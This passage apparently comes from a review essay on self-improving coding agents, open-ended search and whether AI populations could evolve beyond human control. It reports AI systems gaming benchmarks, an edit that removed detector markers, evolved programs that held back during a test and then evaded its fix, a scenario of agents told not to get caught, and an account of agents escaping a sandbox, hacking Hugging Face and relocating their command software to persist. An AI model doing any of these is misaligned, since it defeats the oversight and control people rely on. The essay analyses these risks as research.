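A further experiment tested whether the meta agents had become better at improving agents in general. The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and had them produce agents for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. The hyperagents were still good at generating improvements, and nearly all of the benefit came from the transferred meta agent rather than the task agent. Useful edits included memory that persists between cycles and a record of each version's performance. This result is better evidence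 than a rising coding score that the system improved at self-improvement, because it separates skill at editing agents from skill at the task.

The language model, the tasks and the scoring stayed fixed, as did the method of choosing parents in the main experiments. *Hyperagents* therefore does not claim to have shown improvement that speeds itself up or continues without limit.

The Mendel Gödel Machine (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) gives the editing agent more information. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by their descendants' success, both base each edit on one failed attempt at one task. It is hard to tell from a single failure whether the scaffold is weak or the problem is peculiar to that task. The Mendel Gödel Machine adds two kinds of comparison, both using logs already in the archive. An agent can compare its own attempts at different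 tasks to find a recurring fault, or compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another lineage. In the second case, it works out what the other agent did differently and writes its own version instead of copying the code.

A simplified example shows why comparing failures helps. Suppose a task succeeds only if five parts of the scaffold all work. If only one is broken, an agent that edits one at random after a single failure has a 20 percent chance of choosing the right one. If a second task fails for the same reason, and the two tasks have only two of those parts in common, the chance rises to 50 percent. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a model in which the comparisons are sound. If the two failures had unrelated causes, comparing them would direct the edit to the wrong place.

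With this method, a scaffold built for Qwen3.6 35B, an openly available model, raised the model's Polyglot score from 50.8 to 93.3 percent. The same scaffold scored 96.9 percent with a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Measuring how much the scaffold contributed to that score requires comparing it with DeepSeek's score using a simpler scaffold.

### Improvement without scores

All these systems run each new agent on tasks and use the results to guide the search. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, 2026) introduces ELITE (from "Explore-then-Integrate"), a method that uses no task results while the agent is evolving.

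ELITE keeps one agent at a time and runs for ten generations. In each generation, the language model reads the agent's code and a short history of earlier edits, then writes seven proposals, each with a limitation of the current code and a way to fix it. The agent carries out each proposal separately on a fresh copy of the same parent. A script then excludes any child that does not compile, cannot load its tools or has changed files it should not touch.

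The agent next compares the remaining children, reads the most promising ones in full and writes a single new version that combines their compatible ideas. A stricter script checks that this version matches tool calls with their results, keeps messages in order and stops when it should. If it passes, it replaces the parent, which otherwise stays for another generation.

In one generation, for example, one child had changed the command tool to report whether a command had failed, and another had changed it to read long outputs without stalling. When given a command that printed 100,000 lines and then failed, the first child timed out and the second returned the lines without reporting the failure. The combined version returned the lines and reported the failure. Reading the code can also expose a bad idea. One child had changed the file editing tool to accept text that was only similar to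 what the model asked to replace. It replaced "timeout_ms" when asked to replace "timeout_s", which was not in the file. The combined version still accepted inexact matches, but only if the differences were in spaces at the ends of lines.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines, starting all three from the same agent with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two older methods used scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide their search. The researchers tested the final agents on those 60 tasks and on 50 tasks from each of two other benchmarks, averaging the scores over three runs.

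| Method | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Task tests during evolution | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | | |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43.2 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 4.9 | $8 |

On SWE-bench Pro, ELITE came within three points of the score-driven agents, which had used those tasks for selection. On the other two benchmarks, ELITE improved by 9.3 and 5.3 points, while the score-driven agents hardly changed or got slightly worse. In the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that to show an agent has improved, researchers must compare it with its unchanged version on tasks that played no part in the change. By that standard, all three of ELITE's results count as evidence,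 but the score-driven agents' results on SWE-bench Pro do not.

Overfitting is the natural explanation, but it may not be the only one, because ELITE also gained far more on SWE-bench Pro than elsewhere without using that benchmark's scores. The starting agent probably had faults that especially hurt its performance on those tasks, and any method that fixed them would produce a large gain there.

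With a different model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, the starting agent solved 33.3 percent of the SWE-bench Pro tasks. ELITE raised this to 45.6 percent, the Darwin Gödel Machine to 50.0 and the Huxley-Gödel Machine to 48.3. ELITE again did better on the two benchmarks not used for selection. The score-driven methods were each run only once with this model.

### How much selection adds

Ren and colleagues also varied ELITE's design, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The first and last rows of the table are averages over three runs, and each of the other rows comes from a single run.

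| Version of ELITE | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| Keeps the child with the best score on 30 Pro tasks | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| A model chooses one child by reading the code | 83.3% | 68.0% | 64.0% |
| Makes one child and keeps it if it runs | 81.7% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Builds seven proposals into one child at once | 78.3% | 72.0% | 66.0% |
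| No checks that the code still runs | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

Selecting the child with the best score gave the highest result on the benchmark used for selection, but lower results than the full method on the other two. Selection by score therefore seems to have added little general skill. However, each task on the 50-task benchmarks is worth two points, so some of the differences amount to only two or three tasks.

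Most of the improvement on SWE-bench Pro did not depend on choosing among alternatives. The version of the method that made one child at a time gained 21.7 points. In one run of the full method, the researchers later tested all seven children from the first successful generation. Six scored between 76.7 and 83.3 percent and the seventh scored 3.3 percent, so almost any of the model's proposals would have brought a large gain. The combined agent scored 81.7 percent, and the remaining generations raised this to 86.7 percent, a gain of three tasks out of 60, with two temporary declines.

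ELITE has only one parent in each generation, so the selection term in Price's equation is zero and all the improvement counts as transmission.

Some selection remains within each generation, because the agent decides which children's ideas to use, though by judgement instead of by test. In the run that the researchers examined in detail, it used the main idea from 25 of 41 eligible children. This selection may explain why the full method improved on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot while the version with one child at a time did not. But the version that built all seven proposals at once, without first comparing separate children, also gained 8 points on Verified and 2 on Polyglot, so having several ideas in each generation may matter as much as choosing well among them.

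Checking that the code still runs is also a form of selection, for viability instead of skill, and ELITE fails without it. When the checks were removed, its score on SWE-bench Pro ended slightly below the starting agent's, and its scores fell by 12.7 points on Verified and 18.7 on Polyglot. Yet the checks rejected few agents. In the run examined in detail, they excluded 7 of 48 children, six of them by mistake, and 2 of 7 combined agents. A few rejections can matter this much because ELITE keeps a single lineage. If a broken agent becomes the parent, it has to write the next edit, and all later agents inherit its fault.

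The Darwin Gödel Machine's control experiments suggest a larger role for selection. Always editing the latest working agent raised the SWE-bench score by only 3 points, whereas always editing the best one raised it by almost 20. These experiments used a model from 2024, and ELITE used one from 2026. A stronger model proposes fewer harmful edits, which leaves less for selection to remove. But the two studies also differed in their tasks and in how the agents arrived at their proposals, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the model.

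The score-driven methods also had few variants to choose from in the comparison with ELITE. Based on the reported hours and rates, the Darwin Gödel Machine made about 25 edits per run and the Huxley-Gödel Machine about 59, while ELITE made about 80 because it spent no time testing agents on tasks. Selection might contribute more in a longer search, after the faults that a model can find by reading the code have been fixed.

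An experiment with a better starting scaffold partly tests this. Ren and colleagues applied ELITE to mini-swe-agent, an established coding agent, using Claude Opus 5.5. The first accepted edit raised the SWE-bench Pro score only from 71.7 to 73.3 percent, but after six accepted edits it had reached 83.3 percent. The final agent also gained 8 points on SWE-bench Verified and 6 on Polyglot. A model can therefore improve a scaffold that people have already refined, at least for a few generations, without scores to guide it.

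Removing scores from the loop also prevents an agent from raising its chance of survival by gaming a benchmark. But the model's own judgement replaces the benchmark, and nothing in the loop corrects the model if it chooses the wrong changes. Two of the five edits that ELITE accepted in the traced run made the agent worse, and the researchers learned this only when they tested the agents afterwards.

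### What a fixed model limits

The Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents, the Mendel Gödel Machine and ELITE change the scaffold but not the weights. Zhou and colleagues divide the scaffold into assets (such as stored notes, skills and tools) and the architecture that controls how the agent works. Changes to the architecture usually affect more decisions than changes to the assets, and changes to the weights can affect all of them. The more decisions a change affects, the harder it is to trace its effects or undo it.

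People could find the change that removed the markers by reading the edited code, and they could undo it by restoring the old lines. If training had instead taught the model to imitate tool output without the markers, the detector would have failed in the same way, but no line of code would have shown why.

Scaffolds can bring out abilities that a model already has. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of task in 30 percent of attempts. A scaffold that makes three independent attempts and always recognises a correct answer succeeds 66 percent of the time. If the model never solves the task, extra attempts do not help, but the scaffold might still help by supplying missing information or dividing the task into parts that the model can do.

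The agents' scores vary with the underlying model. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench scaffold scored far higher with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with o3-mini, and ELITE's final agents scored far higher with DeepSeek than with Qwen.

A fixed model also limits the search, because the same model usually writes the edits. If it cannot detect a certain fault, that fault may persist in every lineage, however large the archive, when all the agents run on the same weights. Better tools can help the model find more faults, so a scaffold can become better at improving itself, but the tools do not change what the model has learned.

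The limit can still be far above the starting score. Qwen3.6 35B solved about half the Polyglot exercises with its first scaffold and over 90 percent with its evolved one, although its weights did not change. An evaluation that tests a model with only one scaffold, especially a simple one, may therefore underestimate what the model can do.

To improve further, an agent would have to change its weights or use a different model. Zhang and colleagues envisage agents that rewrite their own training code and train new models, but they left this for later work because it needs so much computation. Systems such as SWE-RL and Agent-RLVR already use feedback from coding tasks to train weights. An ELITE run with DeepSeek cost about $8, far less than training a new language model. For now, an agent that can no longer improve by changing its scaffold can improve more cheaply by switching to a better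 model when a developer releases one than by training one. It may be able to keep its scaffold when it switches, as the move from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed.

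## What lets improvement continue

Most searches for better software level off. In the ELITE run that researchers traced in detail, one early generation produced most of the gain. The fixed model behind such agents also limits how much later edits can add. Biological evolution and human technology have kept producing new things for far longer, and researchers call such processes open-ended.

### A definition of open-endedness

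Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define the term from the point of view of an observer. The observer watches a system produce a series of artifacts, such as programs or aircraft designs, and tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

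Novelty: for every t and every T > t, some later T′ > T has E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Novelty means that however much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is still to come. A repeating pattern such as 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 is not novel in this sense, because after a few rounds the observer predicts every number correctly. Random noise is not novel either. Once an observer of dice rolls has learned that each face comes up a sixth of the time, later rolls are as hard to predict as earlier ones, but no harder.

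Learnability means that seeing more of the past makes any given future artifact easier to predict. Hughes and colleagues illustrate a failure of this condition with a noisy television that someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels. Each switch can surprise the viewer, but seeing the old channels doesn't help the viewer predict the next one.

The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. A mouse would find a series of aircraft designs novel but could not learn from it. An engineering student would find the series both novel and learnable, and an alien who had mastered aerospace engineering would find nothing new in it. A system could therefore remain open-ended for a very capable AI after people could no longer follow it. Hughes and colleagues argue that, for safety, open-endedness should be judged from the perspective of human observers.

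The definition of open-endedness does not include usefulness, which counts only if the observer considers it when choosing which errors matter. Open-ended improvement therefore requires more than open-endedness, because a system could keep producing learnable surprises that are of no use to anyone.

Open-ended improvement can also level off. AdA, an agent trained on 25 billion possible variants of tasks in a simulated world, gained new abilities for about a month of training before its progress began to slow. POET, which evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them, must level off once its agents can cross every terrain its settings can describe. Hughes and colleagues argue that language models trained on a fixed collection of text face a similar limit, because an observer who has fully modelled the text has nothing left to learn. They allow that a model could escape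 this limit by recombining ideas and checking them against some outside measure of validity.

### Stepping stones

Complex abilities usually build on simpler ones, which must survive long enough to be built on. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested how much this matters, using digital organisms in Avida. They rewarded organisms for performing any of nine logical functions. The hardest, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match. Avida's only logical instruction is NAND, and EQU takes at least five uses of it. Performing EQU multiplied an organism's energy supply by 32, while the simplest functions doubled it.

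| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU failed to evolve it even though they produced more genomes, an average of 21.5 million each, compared with 12.2 million in populations rewarded for every function. The researchers also withdrew the reward for each simpler function and each pair of them in turn. At least one population evolved EQU in every case, so no particular simpler function was essential.

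Lenski and colleagues also traced one successful lineage step by step. EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change. Of these, 45 raised fitness, 48 had no effect on it and 18 lowered it. The change just before EQU destroyed the organism's ability to perform the NAND function and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that change in the first organism with EQU, EQU disappeared. A search that accepted only improvements would have discarded this organism's parent.

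One might object that the researchers biased the experiment by rewarding functions that lead to EQU. They reply that evolutionary theory predicts complex features only where simpler ones are also useful, so the experiment tested the right claim. Even so, an engineer who wants an unprecedented ability may not know which steps to reward. In this experiment it was easy to guess which steps might help, because all nine functions are combinations of NAND.

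### When pursuing a score blocks the goal

Selecting for the final goal can steer a search away from it. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a woven finger trap, which tightens when someone pulls and loosens only when they push both fingers further in. The paper's experiments used simulated robots in a maze. If robots are scored by their closeness to the exit, one stuck in a dead end beside the exit scores higher than one that has started down the correct route, which at first leads away. Selection then fills the population with robots in the dead end.

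Only a robot at the exit gets a perfect score, so the measure identifies the goal correctly, but it is a poor guide to getting there. This problem is different from gaming the measure. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that it worsens as goals get harder, because a small rise in the score then reveals less about how to reach the goal.

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards behaviour unlike anything seen before. In the maze, a robot's behaviour is where it ends up, and its score is the average distance from there to the nearest places other robots have reached. A dead end stops earning points once several robots have visited it, so the search moves on. Novelty search found the exit in significantly fewer attempts than the search that rewarded closeness. In a second experiment, two-legged robots bred for novel movement walked further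 than robots bred to walk far. Novelty search also tends to produce more complex behaviour over time, because the number of simple behaviours is limited.

Novelty search suits a maze because the robots can end up in only a limited number of places. Hughes and colleagues warn that in a domain as large as mathematics, an open-ended search could get lost in obscure theorems. Lehman and Stanley do not claim that novelty search solves every problem.

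An archive can preserve stepping stones while still selecting programs by score. MAP-Elites, a widely used method, divides possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best program found in each. A slow program that behaves unusually can stay in the archive alongside a fast conventional one because they are in different cells and don't compete. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive has a similar effect because low-scoring agents still have some chance of becoming parents.

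### Judging an agent by its descendants

A system that keeps an archive of agents must still choose which one to build on next. It usually picks a high scorer, but an agent that is good at a task may not be good at producing better agents. Similarly, in Harris's theoretical work on lineage exponents, a program's own fitness does not determine how its lineage fares.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine scores an agent by its clade, which consists of the agent and all its descendants. The quantity of interest is clade metaproductivity (CMP), the expected score of the best agent that the clade will eventually contain. Nobody can know that in advance, so the system estimates it from the tests run so far:

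estimated CMP = S / (S + F)

S and F are the numbers of tests that members of the clade have passed and failed. Suppose agent A and its two children take 10 tests each and pass 6, 2 and 1. The clade has passed 9 of 30, so its estimate is 0.30. Agent B passes only 4 of 10, but its two children pass 7 each, so its clade's estimate is 18 out of 30, or 0.60. A method that used only each agent's own score would build on A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually build on B. To allow for luck, it adds a random amount to each estimate, and this amount varies more for clades that have had few tests.

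The Huxley-Gödel Machine decides separately when to create an agent and when to test an existing one. It runs one test at a time and can abandon an agent after a few failures, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine gives every new agent that works a batch of tests at once.

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* compares its system with the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, another coding agent that edits itself. The correlations in the table show how well each method's ratings of agents predicted the best score among their descendants, with more weight given to agents that had more tests.

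| | SICA | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, SWE-bench Verified | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Correlation, Polyglot | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Final score, 60 SWE-bench tasks (start: 40.0%) | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Final score, Polyglot (start: 20.3%) | 25.4% | 27.1% | 30.5% |
| Processor hours, SWE-bench | did not finish | 1,231 | 517 |
| Processor hours, Polyglot | 572 | 2,385 | 347 |

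The evidence that an agent's own score poorly predicts how well its descendants will do is stronger than the evidence that the new method finds much better agents. On SWE-bench, the new method leads the Darwin Gödel Machine by two tasks out of 60. Without the weighting, the correlation on SWE-bench also drops to 0.51, not far above the 0.44 for SICA. The new method saves a lot of time, but part of the saving comes from running many edits and tests in parallel.

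A longer search used all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 8,000 tests, and raised the score of an agent based on GPT-5 mini from 53.2 to 61.4 percent. Some of the improvement generalized to tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, where the final agent solved 40.1 percent, compared with 34.8 percent for the starting agent.

### Predicting a change before testing it

Testing accounts for much of the cost of these searches, so it would help to spot bad changes before testing them. *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, October 2026) adds a forecaster to Hyperagents for this purpose. When the meta agent drafts a change, the forecaster reads the code and the history of earlier changes, then predicts the result on each task. If the predicted total is below the parent's actual score, the meta agent reads the forecast and may revise the draft once. The system then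 tests the new agent regardless of the forecast.

The forecaster is itself a program that the system can improve. Every five generations, the meta agent rewrites it based on its past mistakes. The new version replaces the old one only if it predicts the next five changes better.

Over five runs of each method, the median gain over the starting agent on 166 held-out coding exercises was 13.25 percentage points with the forecaster and 5.42 without it. The best score found so far, averaged over the whole run, was 46 percent higher with the forecaster. Forecasts use computation, and with equal computing budgets this advantage shrank to about 11 percent. Rewritten forecasters beat their predecessors in 19 of 28 comparisons, which suggests that forecasting improved, though unevenly.

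Looking one step ahead does not solve the problem of stepping stones. In Lenski's experiment, a one-step forecast would have correctly predicted that the mutation just before EQU was very harmful. Xie and colleagues suggest predicting the effect of whole sequences of changes, so that a system could accept an unpromising step if it makes later improvements possible.

### Opponents that change

A fixed test stops guiding selection once most candidates pass it. One remedy is to let the test evolve as well. Taylor describes an experiment in which Danny Hillis bred programs that sort lists of numbers, along with the lists used to test them. He rewarded programs for sorting correctly and rewarded lists that the programs failed to sort. The resulting programs were consistently better and faster than those bred on a fixed set of lists.

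In nature, a species must keep adapting just to hold its position, because its competitors and parasites adapt too. Biologists call this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, studied such a contest in Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share one simulated memory. A warrior wins by making its opponents crash, for instance by overwriting their code with an instruction that stops them. A language model wrote and altered the warriors, and MAP-Elites sorted them by how many processes they started and how much memory they used, which kept them varied. Each round searched for a warrior that could beat the champions of all earlier rounds.

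After a single round against one opponent, the warriors were specialists. Together they could defeat or match 283 of 294 human-written warriors, but a typical one defeated only about 28 percent. Over further rounds the champions became more general, although the human-written warriors played no part in selection. Champions from separate runs also became more similar in behaviour.

This is useful progress, but it looks more like convergence on a good all-round strategy than endless novelty, partly because of how the contest is designed. Each new warrior faces every past champion, which prevents the search from cycling through the same strategies, as it might if each warrior had to beat only the last one. But the newest champion is one opponent in ten after ten rounds and one in a hundred after a hundred, so the contest changes less with each round and the pressure to adapt weakens.

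Co-evolution can fail in other ways. Lehman and Stanley list earlier experiments in which both sides settled into mediocre play, cycled through the same strategies, or grew so unequal that the weaker side could no longer learn from losing.

### Evaluators that change

In Core War, a simulator determines which program wins. Nothing comparable can determine whether a scientific paper is good, so automated searches often use a language model as the judge. If the judge never changes, it will keep missing the same kinds of flaws. A judge that improves along with the agents might learn to catch them, but its standard could also drift until the agents and the judge both score well on work that has got worse.

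Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, try to get the benefit without the drift. Their system keeps agents and evaluators in the same archive and divides the search into periods. Within a period, one fixed evaluator scores all the agents, while the system tests rival evaluators on a fixed set of examples that people have already judged, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected. At the end of the period, the best rival replaces the current evaluator if it does better on those examples. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from a lenient evaluator and a strict one are not comparable.

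The fixed examples limit how much accuracy a single replacement can lose. If the system measures each evaluator's accuracy to within η, the new evaluator's true accuracy can be at most 2η below the old one's. If η is 2 percentage points, the loss is at most 4 points. But if each replacement relied on fresh measurements, these losses could add up over several replacements.

On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, one search for better agents used an evolving code reviewer in addition to the ordinary tests. Its best agent passed 82.1 percent of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0 percent for a search with a fixed evaluator. The two searches did about equally well at first, but the fixed-evaluator search then found no better agent for the rest of its run, while the other kept improving.

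Changing the task can have a similar effect. In another experiment, agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot to walk. When the researchers put progressively larger obstacles in the robot's path, all five searches found a reward function that could also teach it to jump, although jumping was not a goal of the search. Without the obstacles, three of five searches found one.

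The results are harder to interpret when models do all the grading. In mathematics, the best proof-writing agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7 from a panel of three AI graders, while a human-designed system averaged 4.07. One of the graders had evolved in the same search as the agent. Without that grader, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08, so the lead disappeared. The agent still beat the one from the fixed-evaluator search, which averaged 3.60.

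The paper-writing experiment exposed a bias that the human-judged examples had not corrected. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues therefore began to reward new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates but was somewhat less accurate on the human-judged examples. In changing the standard, they assumed that the earlier acceptances were mistakes, and they did not have people read those papers to check.

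With the same search resources, four AI reviewers accepted an average of 38.8 percent of papers from the co-evolved writer, up from 21.8 percent for the fixed-evaluator writer. One reviewer's acceptance rate rose from 12 to 43 percent, while the strictest reviewer's rose from 1 to 2 percent. Greater acceptance by some AI reviewers is weaker evidence of improvement than a rise in the number of working programs.

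### Goals without a good score

Scores capture only some parts of research well. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported on research that can be scored in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten ways a language model can misbehave that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, flattery of users and leaking private information. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a training method, train a small model with it for about half an hour and send the result to a separate evaluator. All five could see one another's results.

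The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed. The evaluator combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. With two benchmarks, closing 80 percent of one gap and 20 percent of the other would give 40 percent. The evaluator also disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

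For all ten failures, the top method improved the model on a held-out benchmark. Using several benchmarks was important, since searches that used only one did not produce general improvements. Variety in the ideas seemed to matter less. It declined slightly during the searches while the scores kept rising, perhaps because the scores were already guiding the searches well.

The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, while the human ideas closed 20 percent. The comparison favored the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing results and the people could not. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it is somewhat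 too high. In another test, starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

Choosing what to research is a different skill, and there is usually no score for it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this skill by showing models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which one experienced researchers preferred. Its 92 pairs come from cases where the researchers had discussed their disagreements and felt strongly about their choice. An experienced researcher would agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

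With only 92 pairs, the 60 percent score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so even the best model may have done little better than guessing. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and they may not prefer the proposal that would succeed.

### Whether gains compound

Gains compound when each improvement makes the next one larger or easier to make. In a simple model, the first round of improvement adds 10 units of ability and each later round adds r times as much as the one before. If r is below 1, the total approaches 10/(1 − r), which is 20 units when r is 0.5 and 100 when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, the total has no limit. A test score cannot show unlimited growth directly, because it stops at 100 percent however able the agent becomes.

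A better test is whether the improved improver also helps with a new problem. After evolving on other tasks, the meta agents in Hyperagents produced better agents for grading mathematics. Xie and colleagues obtained a similar result with their forecaster. A search using a forecaster that had evolved on paper review and robotics produced mathematics graders that were 4 percentage points more accurate than those from a search with a new forecaster, and 8 points more accurate than those from a search without one.

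These effects are modest, and each covers one transfer. Most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain on SWE-bench did not come from better editors. The Red Queen Gödel Machine shows that a fixed evaluator can make a search level off earlier, but its runs include only a few changes of evaluator. None of these systems has shown gains that grow from round to round, and all keep the model's weights fixed.

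AI developers can change a model's weights, so their research is a more important case. AI systems have already sped up some of the work that produces their successors. AlphaEvolve, for instance, slightly shortened the training of its own language model. This is a feedback loop, but one gain that small adds very little to the next round.

Agents can also do whole research projects when progress is easy to measure. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic had nine agents look for better ways to train a model without the correct answers. A score of 1 meant doing as well as a model trained with those answers. Starting from a baseline that people had tuned, the agents reached 0.97 after five more days and a combined 800 hours of research, which cost about $18,000. The score had almost no room left to rise, so the experiment shows fast progress on a defined problem but not what would follow.

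According to the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, the Anthropic Institute's article "When AI builds itself" says that Claude already matches or surpasses people at writing code and running experiments, but that people still clearly have better research taste.

Research can speed up only so much if part of the work remains slow. Suppose choosing directions takes a fifth of a project's time and carrying them out takes the rest. If AI makes the second part ten times as fast, the whole project becomes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the second part took no time, the project would be only five times as fast. Running many experiments that need little computing can partly replace good judgement, as it did when agents tried 150 methods against a clear score. This works less well when each experiment means training a large model, because the supply of computing hardware then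 limits how many ideas anyone can try.

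## Whether AI populations outside human control would evolve

In the experiments so far, people supplied the computers that self-improving agents ran on and set the rules for which versions to keep. An agent that copied itself to other people's machines would escape both kinds of control. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a population of such copies would evolve, and whether something similar is already happening inside companies. Separating spreading from improving makes their dispute easier to follow.

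### Spreading, improving and doing both

Copying alone makes a program more widespread and harder to remove, but it adds no new abilities. A thousand copies of an agent that can defraud people by email can reach about a thousand times as many victims as one copy, and anyone who wants to get rid of the agent has to find and clean every machine it runs on. Identical copies also share every weakness, so a security update that stops one should stop the rest.

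When a developer selects which versions of an agent to keep, the agent becomes more capable but does not spread. It may learn to game its tests as well as do its work, but the developer still controls the machines and can stop the run or return to an earlier version. Most of the harm would come later, if people deployed the agent because of an inflated test score, or if someone stole it or used it for crime.

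A population of AI agents that both replicated and improved itself without supervision would be harder to deal with than one that did only one of these. New abilities could appear on machines that nobody was watching, and nobody could restore an earlier version. Attempts to remove the copies would also select for those that were hardest to remove. Nobody has reported such a population.

### The argument from competition

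Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution could make AI dangerous even if no agent ever escapes. He starts with the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI development meets all three, since companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and imitate whatever succeeds. A model trained from scratch still inherits traits if the company reuses the designs and data that worked last time, so the second condition does not require reproduction.

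Hendrycks expects this process to favour selfishness, meaning behaviour that helps a system's own information spread, often at the expense of others. This behaviour need not be intentional. In his main example, most companies tell their agents not to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes do better, and competitors will adopt agents like it or lose business. Meanwhile, managers who have checked an agent's work for months without finding a mistake stop checking. They give it vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and authority over other agents.

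Hendrycks calls this story speculative, and he grants that worldwide coordination could prevent the competition that drives it. Without such coordination, he thinks it would not be enough for some developers to build altruistic agents, because other developers' agents would outcompete the altruistic ones.

If Lewontin's conditions hold, selection will occur, but the conditions don't determine which traits it will favour. Suppose agents with the looser rule start as 1 percent of all agents, and their ratio to the others grows by 10 percent each time companies replace their systems. They will make up half of all agents after about 48 replacements. But if fines and lost customers cost more than the rule-breaking earns, the covariance in Price's equation is negative and these agents die out.

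### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, and many breeds became meek and obedient. Hendrycks deliberately ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology, but Boudry and Friederich think it matters a great deal for predicting whether AI will be selfish. In their view, Hendrycks shows that AI undergoes selection in a broad sense that includes breeding, then predicts the results of blind selection.

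Their test for domestication is who controls reproduction. By that test AI is still domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop and release. AI development also differs from typical Darwinian evolution because developers mix lines of descent when they copy ideas from one another's systems, and because they can make large changes whose effects they partly foresee.

Market competition doesn't necessarily reward danger either. Airlines compete, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators demand safety. After the 1988 Lockerbie bombing revealed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI may be harder to regulate, since it has far more uses than an aircraft and its makers do not understand its inner workings. They also warn that a domesticated system can be dangerous, since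 an army could select AI for lethality, much as some people breed dogs to fight.

However, breeders can select only on what they can observe, and Hendrycks lists merely appearing useful among the traits that could help an AI spread. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI which hides selfish aims must already have them, so the argument risks being circular. Evolution could explain those aims only if each generation were slightly more selfish than the last and the designers never responded effectively.

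Selection led Avida programs to hold back during Ofria's test even though they had no aims to hide, which weakens the charge of circularity. However, Ofria noticed and changed the test, as Boudry and Friederich expect developers to do. The programs then evolved a way around his first fix.

Agents can also evade control without evolving. A reader's comment on Boudry's essay *What Does AI Want?* describes a system of AI agents, built on OpenAI models, that broke out of an isolated sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The reader considers this self-preservation in effect, because the system kept moving its command software between public services over a weekend without human help. Nothing in the account suggests that the system had evolved a drive to survive, but the incident shows that people who control which systems get copied may still not control what those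 systems do.

### Evolvable AI

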